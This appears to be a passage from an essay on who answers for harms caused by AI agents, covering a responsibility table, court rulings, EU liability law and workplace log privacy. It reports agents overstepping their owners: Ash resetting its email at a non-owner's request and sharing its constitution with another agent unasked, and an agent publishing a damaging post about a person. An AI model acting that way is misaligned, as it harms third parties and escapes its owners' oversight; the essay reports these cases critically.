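Shapira and colleagues use their first case, in which Ash reset its email at a non-owner's request, to ask who is to blame. They leave open whether the fault lies with the person who asked, the agent, the owner who hadn't set access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model. By responsibility they mean that of people and institutions, and they don't claim that an agent is a moral agent. At a minimum, they want those who build and deploy agents to state what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures remain.

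It seems fairest to judge each party by what it knew and what it could have changed:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member | The request, and sometimes the approval | Deliberate harm, and careless approval |
| Owner | The agent's tools, instructions and supervision, and whether it runs at all | Unnecessary powers, and failure to stop it after a warning |
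| Administrator | Which agents enter the workspace, and often what they can read there | Admitting an agent that has no answerable owner |
| Platform | Accounts, labels and removal | Misleading identities, and reports it ignored |
| Model provider | Training, and access if it hosts the model | Foreseeable failures that it could have reduced |

In the eleventh case, most of the blame would fall on the impostor, who knew that the accusation was false. But an owner who lets an agent email everyone it knows without approval has also made a mistake, even if someone else exploits it. Holding one of them responsible doesn't excuse the other. The developers of the connecting program are also responsible if their software accepts a display name as proof of identity.

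In a comment, the crabby-rathbun account defended its operator. It argued that the operator's instruction not to waste time on disputes came only after the incident, and that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is a poor defence, because the operator could have switched the agent off, taken away its ability to publish, or read each post first. Nobody could have predicted that particular post, but an agent's unpredictability is a good reason to check its posts before publication.

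Model providers have limited control over the agents that use their models. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer, but it may see only part of what an agent does if the owner keeps switching models. If the owner downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the provider sees nothing. The provider is still responsible for how it trained the model, but it can't supervise every channel where someone uses it.

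Responsibility is hardest to trace when one agent prompts another. An agent named Ash shared its constitution with another agent, Jarvis, without anyone asking it to. If Jarvis had then banned someone, its log would have begun with Ash's message, and an investigator would have needed Ash's log to find the person responsible. The two logs might have different owners, so each entry should include the ID of the message that caused it.

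### What the law settles

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a company would be unwise to rely on the argument that its agent acted alone.

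The second ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), concerns a defamation claim over a model's output. ChatGPT had generated a false statement for a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the statement and partly because the host hadn't shown that the company was at fault. A court might rule differently on MJ Rathbun's post because it was public and persuaded readers, but Shambaugh would still have needed to know whom to sue.

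Legal scholars cited by Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways to hold developers liable. Under product liability, a company pays for harm caused by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court can take away profits a company has made unjustly at others' expense.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a damaged reputation alone, so it wouldn't help Ravi. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

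### Colleagues in the log

A log detailed enough for investigators to answer every question about an agent also reveals a lot about the people around it. Suppose forty people each make five requests a day, and the gateway gives the model 50 recent messages with each request. A log that stores everything the model reads would accumulate 10,000 message copies a day. Many would come from people who had never addressed the agent, and the copies would remain even if the senders deleted the originals.

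Storing message IDs and hashes avoids most of this copying, but deleting a message then also deletes the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies only when the agent does something with consequences outside the conversation, such as sending an email or banning a member.

Even a log with no message text can be used to monitor colleagues. Slack recommends dashboards for tracking an agent's performance, but a manager who sorted the same data by user_id could see who works late, who makes the most requests and whose requests fail most often. Employees who suspected this might ask a colleague to put their questions to the agent, and the log would then list the wrong person as the requester. Dashboards should group results by agent and show individuals only during an investigation.

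European human rights law limits this kind of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's private messages on an account he had opened at its request to answer customers. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to private life, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring. Telling employees that the agent is logged might not be enough if the log also contains their conversations with each other.

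People need different levels of access. Any member could see who triggered a public action, as long as the request was public too. Lena should be able to open private requests and the messages the agent read, but only for a particular complaint, and the system should record that she did so. Ravi is entitled to an explanation and a correction. It is less clear whether he should learn Tom's name if Tom only asked a careless question through a private form. Tom should have a chance to explain himself first.

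Keeping records for longer also helps with late complaints but means holding more private material. If 95% of complaints arrive within 90 days, keeping full copies for a year instead of 90 days means holding about four times as much private material to cover the other 5%. The EU's data protection law sets no fixed period but forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agent that repairs builds wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that a company uses to evaluate its staff would.

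For most channels, it makes sense to delete the full copies after about three months and keep the list of requests, approvals and actions for longer. If someone complains about a task, deletion of its records should pause. The owner shouldn't be able to override that pause or hold the only copy of the records.
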